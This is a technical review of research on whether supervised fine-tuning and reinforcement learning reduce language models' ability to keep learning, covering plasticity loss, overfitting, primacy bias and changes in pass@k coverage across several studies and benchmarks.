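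The second step resets selected neurons. It compares the overtrained model with the base model on sample answers and picks the positions where entropy differs most, which are mainly logical connectives. At each position, it estimates how much every neuron raises the score of the chosen token. For neurons that write directly to the model's main internal signal, the estimate is the neuron's activation multiplied by how strongly its output favors that token. The 1% of neurons that contribute most get their base-model weights back. Unlike resets in deep RL, which revive inactive neurons with random weights, this step targets neurons that contribute too much.

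The repaired model gained 12.1 points from RL, compared with 7.9 for the moderate model. Most of that 4.2-point difference comes from the repaired model's lower starting score, since it began 3.7 points behind and finished 0.5 points ahead. The repair had removed skills that the model then relearned during RL.

Even the half-point lead is doubtful. The repaired model was slightly worse at math, and its whole lead comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. It scored 26.2% there, and the moderate model scored 22.9%. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. On the other two benchmarks outside math, both models scored lower than guessing would. The models probably often failed to give an answer the grading script could read, so these scores may reflect formatting more than knowledge.

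The repair raised the math score from the overtrained model's 17.5% to 19.7%. Averaging the weights alone achieved most of this gain, scoring 19.3% on math and 17.0% overall. The neuron reset's contribution is less certain. When Liu and colleagues reset 1% of neurons per position, the overall score was 17.5%, but resetting 0.5% gave 16.7% and resetting 4% gave 15.6%, both below the 17.0% without a reset.

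They also repaired the moderate model, which raised its overall score from 17.0% to 17.6% but lowered its math score from 20.0% to 18.9%. They take the higher overall score as a sign that even moderate SFT leaves some rigidity. But the score could equally have risen because moving the model toward the base model restored general abilities that math training had weakened.

A second experiment used Qwen3-8B, trained to act as a customer-service agent. After RL, the overtrained version completed 70.3% of retail tasks, the moderate version 78.3% and the repaired version 77.0%. On airline tasks, which were not in the training, the overtrained version did best, completing 19.9%, compared with 16.1% for the moderate version and 17.5% for the repaired version. The harm from overtraining was therefore clear only on the kind of task the models had practiced.

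### Plasticity loss, overfitting or too little exploration

Too much SFT can hurt the final model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found the same pattern with less extreme training. They used SFT followed by GRPO to train hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, eight passes through the SFT data gave better scores before RL than two passes, but worse scores afterwards. Across their Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

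In most of the experiments, two passes through half the examples gave better results than one pass through all of them, both before and after RL. Further passes start to do harm when they mainly increase the model's confidence.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of the result after RL: the loss on held-out examples, which rises when a model overfits, and coverage, or pass@k with many attempts. A model's accuracy can improve while its held-out loss gets worse, because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a model gives the next token in a held-out solution a probability of 10%, and overtraining cuts this to 0.1%. The loss on that token triples, from 2.3 to 6.9, but the model's preferred answer may stay the same.

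The same cut also lowers the chance that at least one of eight answers will include the token from 57% to less than 1%, so RL can rarely reinforce it. Overfitting to the SFT data would then reduce what RL can achieve by limiting exploration, even if the network were still fully able to learn.

Exploration doesn't easily explain the large gradients, though. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the average squared gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to p(1 − p). It falls by a factor of about nine when p rises from 90% to 99%, so a more confident model should have smaller gradients. The larger gradients suggest that the model's outputs had become more sensitive to small changes in its weights. That fits the sharp landscape Lyle and colleagues describe and the fragility Springer and colleagues found after long pretraining. So the network may also be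 somewhat damaged.

In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, SFT on only the shortest examples raised scores quickly but often led to worse results after RL than SFT on examples of mixed lengths. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes poor results after RL to a mismatch between the example answers in SFT and the model's own answers in RL. Its proposed remedy, PEAR, reweights the SFT loss to correct for this mismatch. PEAR raised pass@8 after RL by up to 30 percentage points on AIME 2025, or nine of the 30 problems. The mismatch could worsen results after RL even in a model that has lost no plasticity.

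Overfitting and lost coverage are therefore the most directly supported explanations for the weaker results after heavy SFT. Plasticity loss in the deep RL sense remains possible, but its best-known cause, moving targets, is absent from SFT. Liu and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any reduced ability to improve through RL, which includes the case where a model never produces a better answer. The simplest remedy is to keep an earlier SFT checkpoint, chosen by held-out loss and pass@k. In the math experiment, this worked about as well as the repair.

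To separate the explanations, researchers could remove exploration by training the 2-pass and 32-pass models on the same example answers in a new subject, as in the Vietnamese test. If the 32-pass model learned more slowly, the network itself would have become harder to train. If it learned as quickly, its trouble with RL would come from the answers it samples. The length of the RL run also matters, because an overtrained model that only learns slowly should catch up in a longer run, while one that has lost good answers altogether may level off at a lower score. *EvoLM* (2025), which introduced the model family, found that the benefits of RL leveled off after four to eight passes through the data in a 1-billion-parameter model.

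## Does reinforcement learning itself wear out the ability to learn?

Liu and colleagues showed that excessive SFT can leave a model that gains less from RL. RL could also have this effect, so that a model gains less from its tenth RL task than if it had trained on that task first. There is some reason to expect this, because RL has moving targets, unlike SFT.

### How PPO agents collapse

In the closest precedent, *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots. As training went on, the signals entering the policy network's last hidden layer grew larger. The layer's rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot setups. Performance collapsed in three games and on three robots. Agents that made more passes through each batch collapsed sooner, but those that made fewer passes also collapsed if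 they trained for long enough.

Plasticity was measured by how well saved copies of each network could learn to imitate a randomly initialized network in a fixed number of steps. Copies saved later in training did worse, with a sharp drop around the collapse, which helps explain why the agents never recovered.

This failure differs from entropy collapse because the collapsed policies had high entropy. Nearly every neuron in the last hidden layer had stopped activating, so the output depended only on constant bias terms. The agent chose almost uniformly among its actions, whatever was on the screen.

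Clipping should have slowed such a change, but it limits each sampled action separately and relies on training in one state barely affecting another. Suppose an agent has two actions and only one working neuron, whose output is 1 in state x and 2 in state y. Both actions start with a probability of 0.50, and the first action turns out well in both states. With ε = 0.2, clipping should keep that action's probability from rising above 0.60. The probability reaches this limit in y when it is 0.55 in x. Clipping then stops samples from y from pushing it higher, but training on x keeps raising the shared weights until the probability in x reaches 0.60, when the probability in y is 0.69.

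Moalla and colleagues reduced the damage by extending the limit to the hidden layer. They added a penalty equal to the average of

‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖²

where φ(s) is the layer's input signal in state s under the current policy, and φ_old(s) is the same signal under the policy that collected the data. With this penalty, performance no longer collapsed on two of the games. Clearing the optimizer's running averages after each batch also raised the layer's rank, but it was not enough to prevent collapse.

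A language model also uses the same weights for every token, so in principle clipping has the same weakness there. But these agents were small networks without normalization layers or weight decay, and the study included no Transformers, the architecture behind language models. Many GRPO runs also make only a few updates per batch. The study shows that PPO can wear out a network's ability to learn, but it doesn't establish that this will happen in a large language model.

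### The same rewards with and without control

Schulz tested how RL affects a language model's later learning, using a design from animal research. In the original experiment, one dog could end a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel, while a "yoked" dog received the same shocks whatever it did.

The first experiment used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each copy played a game in which it answered A or B on each of two turns. In each pair, the copy with control received a reward with probability 0.9 if it answered B and then A, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Separately, each copy lost 0.2 whenever it answered B first.

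After 64 updates of eight games each, Schulz kept only the weights. Each copy of the weights got a fresh optimizer and trained for 32 updates on a version of the game with new answer tokens, with a separate run for each of the four possible answer sequences. A copy's gain was its average performance during those 32 updates minus its performance at the start.

The copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their twins on average (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they gained more in all eight pairs. They learned faster but did not end up better, since both kinds of copy came close to the maximum after 16 updates. On two of the four sequences, they started behind their twins and overtook them within four updates. Schulz repeated the comparison with eight other starting models and found an advantage of 3.02 points. With four starting versions of Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage was 3.90 points.

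A gap between twins could mean that control helped one copy or that meaningless rewards harmed the other. To distinguish these, Schulz trained reference copies without reward learning, using only the supervised updates on a second game that every copy had received.

| Comparison | Difference in gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control minus no reward learning | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
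| Yoked minus no reward learning | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

Uninformative rewards therefore did little or no harm, and most of the gap arose because control helped. Some of that benefit came from practice. Copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 99% of their games, compared with 15% for the yoked copies. When Schulz trained other copies to imitate those answers without the game-by-game rewards, they gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies.

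A second experiment removed the difference in practice by training both copies in a pair on the same prewritten answers in the same order, with two rewards in each batch of eight. One copy was always rewarded for B-then-A, while its twin was rewarded for answers chosen at random. Both then learned a new three-step task by supervised training. Over the first eight updates, the copy rewarded for B-then-A gained 8.67 points more than its twin (interval 7.71 to 9.45), and the difference again had the same sign in all 16 pairs.

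That larger gap is harder to interpret. It is a difference between the two kinds of copy only, so harm from random rewards, which pushed the twin in a different direction at each update, could have caused part of it. The copies with consistent rewards also started the new task 2.92 points ahead, and a higher start can by itself make a probability rise faster.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that even a little RL reduces a network's ability to learn, but they are much weaker evidence about long runs. The first game had only four possible answer sequences, Schulz trained parts of the last four of 28 layers, and reward learning lasted 64 updates. An early benefit can also turn into a loss. Most of the models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* became faster at learning Vietnamese before they became slower.

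### One task after another

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, studied longer sequences in vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, on one simulated manipulation task after another using GRPO. The pretrained weights stayed frozen. Training changed only low-rank adapters (LoRA), which replace each weight matrix W with

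W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. At the default rank of 32, the adapters had about 100 million parameters. The table gives average success rates in percent over all training tasks.

| Benchmark | Before RL | One task after another | Separate adapter for each task | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-spatial | 56.9 | 81.2 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| LIBERO-object | 55.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
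| LIBERO-long-horizon | 83.0 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 90.5 |

Using a separate adapter for each task is close to starting each task with a fresh model, because earlier tasks cannot affect later ones. Sequential training did slightly better than separate adapters on all three benchmarks, so earlier tasks had not made later ones harder to learn. Joint training did better still, but doubling the training on the weakest task closed the largest gaps. A longer run of 30 tasks also showed little forgetting.

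The adapters were essential. When Hu and colleagues trained all the weights on LIBERO-spatial, final success fell to 7.3%. Success on a task dropped by an average of 41 percentage points after the model moved on to others. Adding the two figures suggests a success rate of roughly 48% just after training on each task, below the 57% before any RL. Lost plasticity may explain some of the shortfall, but success on tasks outside the training set had fallen to zero, so the model was probably relearning skills it had forgotten.

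Hu and colleagues argue that adapters can keep learning because RL gives them so little information to store. An attempt scored only as a success or failure provides at most one bit, and the model made only about 50,000 attempts.

The result could extend to text models, because OpenVLA-OFT is structured like a language model and was trained with the same algorithm. But its tasks had a lot in common, and it succeeded in more than half of its attempts before RL. Successive text tasks can be as different as geometry and fact-checking, and a model may almost never succeed at some of them before RL.

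Results from text models are less reassuring. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RL on either math or physics, then started a new RL run on HoVer-hard, a difficult fact-checking benchmark. After math training, accuracy on HoVer-hard fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there until the run ended at step 400, although a model with no earlier RL could learn the task. After physics training, accuracy reached 19.9%.

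They also trained a model on three tasks in a row, for 200 steps each. With RL, the model learned fact-checking, then improved by at most 2.6 points at predicting the output of code, and only partly recovered on physics. Their other method switches between RL and automatic prompt improvement, so the weights don't have to change as much. With this method, the model gained 21.3 points on the code task. A model trained this way on math then learned HoVer-hard about as well as one with no earlier RL.

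This is the strongest evidence here that RL can hamper later RL in a text model, but it does not show that the network had lost its ability to learn. Qwen3-8B starts at only about 2.5% on HoVer-hard, so if it gets even slightly worse, it produces almost no correct answers to reward. At 0%, every answer gets the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from, however plastic its network is. The code task is harder to explain this way, because the model began that stage at 18.5% and should have had both right and wrong answers to learn from.

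### Why a new reference can restart a stalled run

Some stalls end without any change to the policy's weights, so worn-out weights cannot fully explain them. ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged RL, relies on this. The KL penalty pulls harder as the policy moves away from its reference model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the penalty eventually dominates training and suppresses the reward signal. ProRL then replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's running averages. Right after this reset, the KL divergence is zero and the policy retains everything it had learned.

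Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, found this kind of conflict in the middle and deeper layers of a model with 8 billion parameters, where the gradient from the reward often opposed the gradient from the KL penalty. They call the reward gradient the "plasticity gradient", but it describes how strongly the current task pushes the weights, whereas plasticity in deep RL refers to how well the model can learn the next task.

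*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), another NVIDIA report, describes such resets over eight consecutive runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the team extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, with the same data and settings, validation scores rose again. This first reset is the clearest evidence, because later ones often coincided with other changes, such as using 32 answers per question instead of 16. But it changed both the reference and the optimizer, and either could have helped. A stale reference also cannot explain every stall, since many RL runs have no KL penalty.

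Resetting weights erases some of what the model knows. In continued pretraining of a language model, *FIRE* (2026) found that a model with all its weights reset could not outperform the original, even though the original had lost plasticity. ProRL instead keeps the policy and moves the reference to it. Liu and colleagues repair overtrained models by moving the policy back toward the base model.

RL can stall even when there is no neural network to damage. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyze REINFORCE with a separate adjustable logit for each answer and exact gradients, which rules out shared weights and sampling noise as causes. They prove that training can still lead to what they call coverage collapse, where the probability of the best answer shrinks to almost nothing while the average reward rises.

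The policy gradient can initially make the best answer less likely. In one example, three answers have probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, so the average reward is 0.73. Each logit changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is +0.027, +0.119 and −0.146. The best answer has the largest advantage, but the answer with reward 0.9 is so much more common that its logit rises faster, and the best answer's probability falls slightly. The rarer the best answer gets, the more slowly its logit can rise. In the worst case that Huang and colleagues construct, recovery takes exponentially many steps, although the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six.

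A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this, because a strong penalty would also keep the policy from improving. If the reference moves, the penalty can stay strong. Each round then aims for

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref is the latest policy, R(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, with β = 1, the best answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12 in one round and to 0.28 after ten. Huang and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the best possible reward if each round comes close enough to its target.

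Their theory supports the idea behind ProRL, but it may not explain the NVIDIA results. It relies on strong penalties, with β near 1 for rewards on this scale, while *Scaling Up RL* used a β of 0.0001. Their full guarantees for practical algorithms also assume that the model's internal features stay fixed.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would train one text model on many RL tasks in a row, perhaps 30. The tasks could come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of about 100 types of puzzle with automatic checkers. On each task, researchers would also train a fresh copy of the original model in the same way and compare the two. They would need to vary the task order between runs, because harder tasks near the end would otherwise look like lost plasticity. Both models would need a new reference model and a cleared optimizer for every task, and enough training for a slow learner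 to catch up.

The older model would probably also have lower entropy, which could limit its learning even if its network were undamaged. Researchers could adjust the sampling temperature until both models had equal entropy, and use only problems that both solved at similar rates. Training copies of both on the same written answers, as with overtrained SFT models, would then show whether the problem was in the network or in the answers it sampled.

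Experiments need to control for forgetting separately, because a model that has lost useful skills has more to relearn. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model has forgotten. A suitable control would be a model trained with RL on a mixture of all the earlier tasks until its KL divergence matched that of the model trained on them in sequence. Comparing the two would also show whether switching between tasks caused the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that this loss depends strongly on how abruptly tasks change.

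If the older model still learned more slowly, researchers could look for the damage by restoring one part of the network at a time. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) recovered part of the plasticity lost in long supervised training by restoring the readout, the final layer that turns internal activations into token scores. Restoring the readout after many RL tasks would show whether RL damages that layer too. Running the whole test once with adapters and once with all weights trainable would show whether the robot result depends on adapters.

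## Do early experiences lock in what a model learns?

Language-model researchers have borrowed the term "primacy bias" from deep RL and use it for two different problems. In one, the model overfits to the first fine-tuning data, and in the other, pretraining hinders later learning.

### How early data can ruin a robot's training

The term "primacy bias" comes from Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run with soft actor-critic, which stores experience in a replay buffer. One agent trained normally, with one update per timestep. Another collected 100 timesteps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally. The second agent still had not recovered after almost a million more timesteps.

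An agent trained under more realistic conditions, with nine updates per timestep, also performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues gave this agent's replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from it. This test distinguishes primacy bias from poor exploration, where the useful data is missing.

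A replay buffer gives early data extra weight. If an agent draws n stored timesteps at random after each new one, then over a run of T timesteps it will draw timestep t about

n · ln(T / t)

times. In a run of a million timesteps, that is 9.2n draws for timestep 100 but only 0.7n for timestep 500,000.

Nikishin and colleagues' fix was to give some or all of the network new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. For soft actor-critic, they reset the whole network every 200,000 timesteps. The agent forgets how to behave after a reset, but the buffer keeps the experience it needs to relearn. On one task, it regained its earlier performance within a few thousand timesteps. When the researchers tested another algorithm and emptied its buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. They also tried penalizing large weights on the robot that had overfitted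 its first 100 timesteps, but none of the 11 penalty strengths they tested repaired it.

The benefit of resets depended on how heavily the agent reused its data. The table gives average scores for soft actor-critic on ten tasks, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Updates per timestep | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
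| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

With one update per timestep, resets did not help and may have hurt, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Most GRPO runs are closer to that setting than to the others because they reuse their data very little. In another test, with image inputs, resetting the critic, which GRPO doesn't have, helped more than resetting the policy.

A language model also has no such buffer from which to rebuild its skills after a random reset.

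### When the early experience is fine-tuning data

In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu and colleagues repeated the robot experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one copy normally on math preference data with DPO. They trained a second copy for 200 updates on a single small batch, then normally on the rest of the data. The second copy's math score never caught up with the first copy's.

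However, the model may have had little chance to recover. In the paper's standard setup, the model trains on 8,000 examples once, in batches of 128, which takes about 62 updates. If the priming experiment used the same setup, the model made three times as many updates on the first batch as on everything after it. The robot had almost a million timesteps to recover from 100,000 bad updates.

Liu and colleagues also counted dormant neurons while training intensively on reused data. They called a neuron dormant if its output varied far less from token to token than is typical for its layer, whereas Sokar and colleagues had used average activity. The table shows the percentage of dormant neurons with and without the resets described below.

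| Training step | Llama, DPO | Llama, with resets | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| 40 | 44.6 | 7.3 | 43.9 | 31.4 |
| 120 | 57.3 | 13.2 | 36.1 | 13.5 |
| 200 | 59.1 | 16.9 | 25.6 | 13.0 |

The Llama figures are consistent with the model becoming more rigid during training and resets preventing this. The Qwen figures fit this explanation less well, because the share of dormant neurons fell from 44% to 26% without any reset. Liu and colleagues also argue that resets keep the weights from drifting too far, but after 200 steps the Llama model was about as far from its starting weights with resets (0.909) as without them (0.908). They did not test whether the models with fewer dormant neurons learned a new task faster.

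Liu and colleagues' method, LoRR, normally goes through each batch of prompts three times. Before each pass, it partly resets the output projections of the attention layers by averaging their weights with the values from before preference training, which undoes half of the change so far. Like the robot's replay buffer, the initial weights preserve the skills the model needs to keep. When Liu and colleagues applied the reset to all layers instead, the model scored 37.8% on grade-school math, about the same as before training (37.7%), compared with 43.0% for the standard version. LoRR also generates new answers on each pass, mixes in answers from the original dataset, and adds an SFT loss.

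On six math benchmarks, the Llama model averaged 25.6% before training, 26.1% after DPO, 27.2% after three rounds of DPO and 28.4% with LoRR. Only part of that gain comes from the resets. Adding the reset to the rest of LoRR raised the model's score from 41.7% to 43.0% on grade-school math and from 36.1% to 37.9% on competition problems.

A stronger KL penalty also keeps a model near its starting point, and it did almost as well. The best setting averaged 27.5% on Llama and 39.6% on a Qwen model, where LoRR averaged 39.9%. But the paper's main results give 38.0% for LoRR with DPO on the same Qwen model, which is below the KL penalty's score. Four competition problems account for almost all the difference between the two LoRR figures, so this comparison cannot show that resets do anything a KL penalty doesn't.

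Results were also mixed across model sizes. In a test of five Qwen3 models, LoRR beat DPO by 7.6 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.9 at 4 billion and 12.5 at 14 billion. It did slightly worse at 1.7 billion and 2.4 points worse at 8 billion.

These experiments show that a language model can overfit a small batch badly enough to harm later training. They mainly concern preference training with reused data, and Liu and colleagues describe PPO and RLVR as largely unexplored. Models can also overfit in RLVR. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model for 20 passes through the same problems. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those problems rose from 69% to 77%, while its accuracy on other problems stayed around 72%. This overfitting built up late and involved the whole training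 set, so early data had no special role. Researchers could test for primacy bias directly by training two copies of a model on the same prompts in opposite orders and checking whether the first prompts had more influence on the final model.

### When the early experience is pretraining

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen and colleagues blame pretraining for coverage losses. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the digit ranked i in pretraining frequency had a probability proportional to

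i^(−1.2)

which makes the most common digit about 16 times as frequent as the rarest. During GRPO, practice on common digits reduced coverage. Practice on rare digits raised it at first, but coverage then fell as the network forgot the common ones. When pretraining was more uneven, the network took longer to learn the rare digits and changed fewer of its weights.

Coverage is an odd measure for this task because there are only ten possible answers. A network guessing at random has a 99% chance of naming the right digit at least once in 44 attempts. Falling coverage may therefore mean only that the network has become confident in wrong answers, which can happen without damaging its ability to learn.

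To find out whether language models also learn "lazily", Nguyen and colleagues tested how well a straight-line approximation describes a trained model. For a model f with initial weights θ₀ and final weights θ, the approximation is

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f_θ₀(x) describes how the initial model's output responds to small weight changes. If a linear approximation based on this gradient matches the trained model, the model learned lazily. The error is the KL divergence between the real model's predictions and the approximate ones. It was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four public models trained with RL, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained with SFT.

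This is good evidence that RL changed these models little, but it doesn't show that pretraining prevented a larger change. RL runs typically use very small learning rates, and almost any smooth function looks like a straight line over a short enough distance. Slow learning on hard problems can also occur without a rigid network, because the sampled answers are often all wrong, and GRPO then gives the model nothing to learn from.

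Nguyen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on easy, hard or all problems from a math dataset. They had removed problems the model could not solve even after an earlier RL run. The table gives pass@128 in percent.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
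| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems expands coverage and training on easy ones shrinks it, but the claimed expansion rests on very small differences. The gain on MATH-500 was 0.2 points, or one problem, and on Minerva the model trained on hard problems did slightly worse than the starting model. They ran each configuration only once.

Chance could account for some of these differences. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which averages its benchmark scores over three runs, reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. If 10% of problems change status and each is equally likely to go either way, the net result would typically vary by 1.2 points on OlympiadBench's roughly 670 math problems and by 1.9 points on Minerva's 272. The 1.1-point gain from training on hard problems is within that range, but the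 losses of about five points on Minerva after training on easy or all problems are well outside it.

Results from a second model support only part of the conclusion. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems lowered pass@128 from 61.0% to 57.8% on OlympiadBench and from 91.3% to 89.1% on MATH-500. Training on all problems lowered them much further, to 50.4% and 83.4%. Across both models and all three benchmarks, coverage was higher after training on hard problems than after training on all problems. Training on hard problems therefore seems to protect coverage, but the evidence that it expands coverage overall is weak.

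Extending the hard-problem run from 512 to 2,048 steps lowered coverage. The model forgot easy problems, and the straight-line approximation became less accurate. However, coverage kept rising on problems that the starting model had never solved. Some of that gain could be due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 68% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so a second round of sampling would solve about a third of such problems missed in the first round, even without training. But chance cannot explain why the gain kept growing, or why training on all problems did not produce it. The longer run probably taught the model to solve some new problems while making it forget others.

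### Why problems solved early get reinforced most

Pretraining can also have a lasting influence on a network that can still learn. Nguyen and colleagues' *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* attributes this to on-policy sampling and interference between problems. It describes a feedback loop in which likely answers gain probability fastest, as in Huang and colleagues' example, so the more common of two correct answers increases its lead.

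Penalizing wrong answers doesn't necessarily help rare correct ones. When training makes a wrong answer less likely, most of the freed probability goes to other answers that are already likely, whether right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy mainly improved on problems whose correct solutions were likely from the start, and tended to fall on problems whose correct solutions were initially unlikely.

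Qwen2.5-Math can solve problems either in ordinary language or by writing code. On the training problems, solutions in ordinary language were more accurate at first, so RL reinforced them and the model gradually stopped writing code. It carried this preference over to the Minerva benchmark, where code had been more accurate, and its coverage there fell.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that coverage fell most between checkpoints where previously correct solutions had become less likely. That correlation is nearly true by definition, since a problem drops out of coverage exactly when its correct solutions become too rare to sample. Their proposed fix, SELF, is better evidence for the feedback account. It trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, so problems the model already solves reliably can no longer dominate training.

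SELF also reverses the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty averages over answers from the current policy, so answers the policy has stopped giving barely affect it. SELF averages over answers from the base model instead. Suppose the base model uses two methods equally often. If the policy uses one of them 99% of the time, the usual penalty is 0.64 and SELF's is 1.61. At 99.99%, the usual penalty rises only to 0.69, but SELF's rises to 3.91, so it continues to discourage the policy from dropping the second method.

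The table gives results on Minerva in percent.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, SELF | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 23.1 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.4 | 30.4 | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.8 | 17.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 57.4 |

Across these three models and four benchmarks, SELF had better coverage than GRPO in all 12 comparisons and than the base model in nine, without resetting any weights. A network too rigid to learn hard problems should have gained much less from changes to its training problems and penalty. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

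### Does RL expand what a model can solve?

This bears on a wider dispute over whether RL teaches language models anything new. The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with RL-trained versions on math, code and visual problems. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. For a 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, the base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that its RL-trained version could.

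The base models' success seems to come from valid solutions rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to grade-school problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Lost randomness explains only part of the RL-trained model's lower coverage. Raising its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved coverage slightly, but it still fell short of the base model. They conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

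Chen and colleagues accept that coverage falls but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem in even one of eight attempts, pass@256 for that problem is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem cannot improve coverage, but it can reduce coverage of other problems. In their 20-pass run, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% after the fifth pass, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

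When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO can't train on such problems because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves no learning signal when all eight answers are equally wrong. Without that subtraction, a reward of −1 for each answer makes all eight less likely. Jin and colleagues found that training only on negative advantages raises entropy sharply, so some of the improvement may come from more varied guesses. Even so, the result contradicts the idea that RL must narrow coverage.

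The best-known opposing result comes from *ProRL*, which reported that long training broadened coverage, especially on puzzle-like tasks that the base model handled poorly. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, *ProRL* attributed earlier losses of coverage to RL runs that were too short and to base models that pretraining had made too specialized.

Later work supports the claim about weak starting ability more than the claim about training length. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on math for just 200 steps. Most often, pass@1 improved and pass@1024 worsened, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. This short run therefore expanded coverage on BoxNet,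 whereas the 2,048-step run on hard math problems had reduced it.

The training data also affected the Qwen model's coverage on a set of programming problems. Coverage moved in opposite directions after training on math alone and after training on math and code.

Wider coverage doesn't prove that a model has learned a new method. If a working method appears in one of every 10,000 answers, the model will solve the problem within 1,024 attempts about 10% of the time. If training makes the method ten times as common, that figure rises to 64%, even though the base model already had the method. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that, without exploration from outside, RLVR mainly reweights the answers a model already samples.

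Cheng and colleagues looked for new methods by comparing answers from the base model and the RL-trained model, with 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to establish that those methods are new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of them.

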